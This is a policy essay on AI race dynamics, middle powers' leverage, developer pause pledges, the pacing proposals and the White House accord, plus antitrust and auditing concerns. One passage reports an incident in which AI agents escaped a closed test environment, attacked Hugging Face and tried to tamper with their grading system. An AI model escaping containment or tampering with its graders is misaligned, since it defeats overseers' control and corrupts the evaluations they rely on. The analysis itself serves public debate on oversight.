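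In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and American export controls keep China short of chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict access to these systems. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a middle power's best protection may be a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut it off. They consider such a position valuable in nearly every scenario, but most valuable in this one.

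The two variables are related, as they acknowledge, which makes the Transform or Die scenario look unstable. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. That lag matters little at today's pace, but it would be a large gap if capability doubled every month. The capability gap therefore stays small during rapid progress only if the time lag also shrinks. Otherwise Transform or Die turns into Chokepoint World, which would probably happen in an intelligence explosion.

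This makes the advice to find chokepoints more urgent but weaker than it sounds. Middle powers would need their leverage most when progress is fast, which is when an embargo on machines would take effect too slowly. Their leverage might still secure access, because a government that expects to need new machines for years has a reason to treat its suppliers well, though stopping a leader close to a decisive advantage is much harder.

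Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve meaningful technological agency. Its stated aim is to keep a choice between the two leaders. The market example supports this, since three countries could obtain what none could alone. But choosing between suppliers gives countries much less influence than having a say in what the suppliers build, and the choice disappears if one supplier wins outright.

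More ambitiously, middle powers could build a third supplier of frontier AI. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht thinks a "Gaullist moment" of reawakening national ambition gives AI safety advocates an opportunity to promote bolder national strategies. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, puts the cost of a joint frontier project by allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea could afford that, since it is roughly 0.6% of their combined output each year. But $500 billion is only half of what MacAskill thinks a single training run could cost by the end of the decade, and the project would initially need American-designed chips.

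A coalition project would also add a competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, enmity is full and μ = 2, going from two teams to three raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 53%. With half as much enmity, it rises from 23% to 32%. The third team would make domination by one of the other two less likely, but only if it stayed close to the frontier. If it lagged by a year, it would add to the pressure on the leaders but couldn't check them.

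### Whether the leverage is enough

Sceptics think middle powers should accept that they are not in charge. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* argues that these countries do not control whether or how AI gets built, but can use it to transform their working economies and bureaucracies. Since they were never going to win the race, they are free to concentrate on using AI well. This is good economic advice, but it does not protect them from a leader in AI that later decides to cut them off or dominate them.

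Siding with one leader is the other modest option. Chatham House finds that it gives a country quick access to the best technology without the cost of developing it, and that it can be the most rational choice for states with acute security threats or little technical capacity. But the country can do little if its patron's priorities change. eva b, in a LessWrong post, calls the extreme case the "Vassal's Wager", in which a state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Countries that join Pax Silica mainly for access are making a mild form of this bet, and the commitment problem gives them reason to worry.

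The post instead recommends that middle powers sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. Members could refuse to build it themselves, but most were not going to build it anyway. To stop the United States or China, they would have to withhold supplies or markets, and Washington could respond by imposing tariffs, denying them chips and models, or withdrawing military protection. A country losing that protection may need it more than a say over AI.

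Retaliation is less of a problem if the coalition makes modest demands. Washington would hardly risk its supply of chipmaking machines to keep British or Japanese experts from testing American models, though it might risk a great deal to avoid a halt to development. Middle powers therefore have a reasonable chance of obtaining testing, incident reports and guaranteed access, but a poor chance of stopping development by themselves. The modest demands are also more useful than they seem, because testers with early access could warn other governments that an intelligence explosion had begun.

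Timing is the hardest part of using the leverage. Cutting off the supply of machines won't make much difference unless it starts a year or two before the critical moment, when the evidence of danger is still weak and Washington has time to look for replacements. The partners can get around this by trading the leverage early for something that lasts, such as inspectors on site or data centres that they own. A promise of future access would be worth much less, because Washington could withdraw it as quickly as it did in June.

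To make such a trade, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would have to agree on their terms before approaching Washington, as MacAskill advises for his shared project. So far Germany and the Netherlands have signed the call for international control, and all four have joined Pax Silica. They could present their terms at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

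## Agreements among AI developers

Middle powers can only put pressure on frontier AI from outside, but the companies that build it could restrain themselves. They should find it easier to agree than governments do, because there are only a handful of them and their leaders can take a position within hours. Some have already promised to stop racing under certain conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

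In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that companies close to AGI would race each other, leaving no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

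This amounts to a voluntary merger with the leader, the kind of step that Armstrong and colleagues' race model supports. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still presented the clause as a way to avoid racing late in AGI development.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and the wording makes it easy to avoid. OpenAI judges whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is. The trigger is also ambiguous. If "success" means building AGI first, four evenly matched developers each have at most a 25% chance, so none would trigger the clause even if AGI were certain within two years. If it means building AGI at all, all four might qualify at once, and the clause doesn't settle who should stop. The clause suits a race with one clear leader, but recent leads have typically lasted about seven weeks.

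OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project now seems to have lapsed. The company published new principles in April 2026, and Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that they no longer mention stepping aside.

### Pauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it weakened this promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

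One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while others are level with it may let a less careful one take the lead. But a model with poor safeguards is just as dangerous when a rival has one too. In the race model, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, which is what makes races dangerous. Under its new rule, Anthropic would come close to doing the same. With leads of a few weeks, the condition for a pause might never be met.

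Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticises another Anthropic pledge, to slow down if every rival did the same, as one "that never has to be kept". This is a little too harsh, because the pledge assures rivals that they would not lose ground to Anthropic by slowing down. But a single rival's refusal would release Anthropic from it. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, a company with three rivals would have to keep such a pledge about half the time, and one with six about a quarter of the time.

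A pause after a company's own accident is easier to arrange. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

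OpenAI could see the problem itself, had its own reasons to fix it, and could pause without anyone's consent. Such a pause lasts only until the company is satisfied with the fix, and its rivals keep working. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger that all developers share.

### From the employees' letter to the White House accord

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It called for an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not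 ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. It said AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The post argues that unless companies and governments prepare in advance, they will be unable to coordinate or will have to use much worse methods, which fits the timing condition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September. In January he had considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, points out. Two things changed his mind: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet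 within 6–12 months. He thought an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
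3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that it took nine hours for all four companies to endorse a slower pace. But Altman had matched only the commitment to the evaluators, and Musk had promised nothing specific.

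ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

The agreement that followed is closer to Zuckerberg's position. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, which makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop common standards.

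Nothing in the accord limits the pace of development, and it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories told the White House on 3 December that they would hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. This is progress on verification, but so far there is no joint limit to verify.

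### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, evaluators and the pace of development. Its most original proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work.

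How much such a rule slows progress depends on how fast companies can build models. The table shows how many model generations a company could complete in a year if it did no work on the next model during the waiting period.

| Waiting period | Six months to build each generation | 30 days | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12 | 52 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
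| 90 days | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

At something like today's pace, the 14-day rule is only a small burden on Anthropic. In an intelligence explosion, a 90-day wait would limit every company to about four generations a year, however good its AI became at research. This is useful because the limit is strictest when a leader could otherwise gain a decisive advantage fastest. That strictness is also why no company would choose the longer wait alone. If a new generation took 30 days to build, a company that waited 90 days would produce three a year while its rivals produced twelve.

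The real effect would be smaller because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Companies could also make each generation a larger jump, or update one model continuously and argue that it was never new. Enforcing the law would require a clear definition of a new model and someone inside the company to check how staff used the model.

Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on what rivals did. The delay is therefore better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause in July, though six weeks is short.

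OpenAI replied within hours with its proposal for shared limits on capability. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new models entirely.

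### Antitrust law and investors

American AI companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts use two tests. If an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, courts condemn it without looking at its effects, so a safety argument would probably not save it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

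An agreement on the pace of development could fall under the stricter antitrust test. Companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but the timetable is what they most need to coordinate. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, and aicentral notes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have not replaced them.

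Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that public statements by the companies' leaders on the day of the essay amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their complaint would therefore not apply to a pause like OpenAI's in July, but it might threaten a pledge that depends on what rivals do. Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the case may still make lawyers reluctant to let executives discuss anything more definite.

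Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate such talks or "at least enable" them. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worry that an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, telling the companies to stop pretending they needed a waiver "so you can form a cartel". A law imposing the same waiting period on everyone would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies can obey a statute without agreeing on anything among themselves.

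Investors might also object to a slowdown. Anthropic went public on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion. According to Tech Trenches, it warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But its share price rose about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors supported the delay, but they clearly did not panic.

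They had little reason to, since Anthropic had released new models three weeks earlier. A year without new products, while rivals kept selling better ones, would be a much harder test. Companies that need to raise money for larger training runs may also be unable to pay for the next one if they slow down.

### How much time a partial pact could buy

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), despite Hassabis's support for pacing. Any developer that carries on at full speed limits what the others can achieve by slowing down.

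Suppose the members of a pact start L months ahead of an outsider and then advance at a fraction r of their normal speed. If the outsider continues at full speed, it catches up after

L/(1 − r)

months. With a seven-month lead over China, this takes 14 months if the members go at half speed and 28 months if they go at three-quarters speed. In both cases, they have delayed the frontier by seven months when the outsider catches up. However sharply they slow down, they can gain only as much time as the length of their lead.

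By this measure, an American pact could not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. He thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so even by his own figures a pact would gain a year at most. If an American company seven weeks behind stays outside the pact, the others gain only seven weeks. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up most of a typical lead.

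The calculation assumes that outsiders advance independently. If Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, slowing American development slows them too. Amodei wants stricter controls on chips and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those controls would lengthen the lead, so a pact could gain more time. Otherwise, a longer slowdown depends on an agreement with China, which companies cannot make on their governments' behalf.

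Open-weight models, about four months behind the frontier, are a separate problem because their developers cannot recall them or control how people use them. An evaluator at the developer's office would see the training but not what happened after someone downloaded the model and removed its safeguards. Sacks argues that Amodei's rules would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. Rules that covered only the largest new models would spare most of these businesses, but would not stop open developers from catching up with a slowed frontier.

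### Who checks the companies

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pause happened. No outsider saw the original training schedule, and the company decides when its security is good enough to resume. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. A false statement in the prospectus could bring legal penalties, which provides some outside check, but investors' lawyers are not well qualified to judge alignment research.

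Embedded evaluators could check most of this if they had access to computing records and could talk to staff. Their independence is less certain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. The article also questions the independence of METR, the research group that Amodei named as a suitable evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

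Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a public authority, and the bank cannot dismiss them or decide what happens to their findings. An evaluator that depends on a company's fees has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Companies could reduce this problem by paying evaluators through a common fund and having an outside body appoint them to each company for fixed terms. Evaluators would also need the right to publish serious findings, since rivals will not slow down because of a report they cannot see.

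Amodei also relies partly on imitation. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators suggests imitation can work for measures that require little sacrifice. It is less likely to work for slowing development, because companies can free-ride on others' restraint. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

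### Whether a pact would concentrate power

Critics see the plan as an attempt by the largest companies to protect their position. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepts a constraint and then asks governments to impose it on competitors, for whom it may be more expensive. Audit costs are largely fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Rules that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would avoid much of this harm, though they would still discourage small companies from growing past the threshold.

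A cartel that keeps prices high is different from an actor that can rule everyone else. Under an agreement on the pace of AI development, each company would keep its own models, staff and data centres, so the members could still oppose each other. But they are not fully independent. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. If the agreement also kept new companies out, the number of developers able to resist a takeover could shrink over time.

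The greater danger comes from limiting the release of models but not their internal use. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. If every leading company did the same without limiting its own research, they could all build hidden leads over everyone else. The waiting period reduces this danger because it restricts a developer's internal use. Amodei's proposal to assess risks before internal use would also help if someone outside the company saw the results.

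Amodei would also let the government block training runs and releases. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who would control it. This gap is serious because a president who could stop any company's training could also stop every company except a loyal one. A safer law would let courts review each decision, apply the same published tests to all developers, and share the results with evaluators from more than one country, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to a committee of that company's board.
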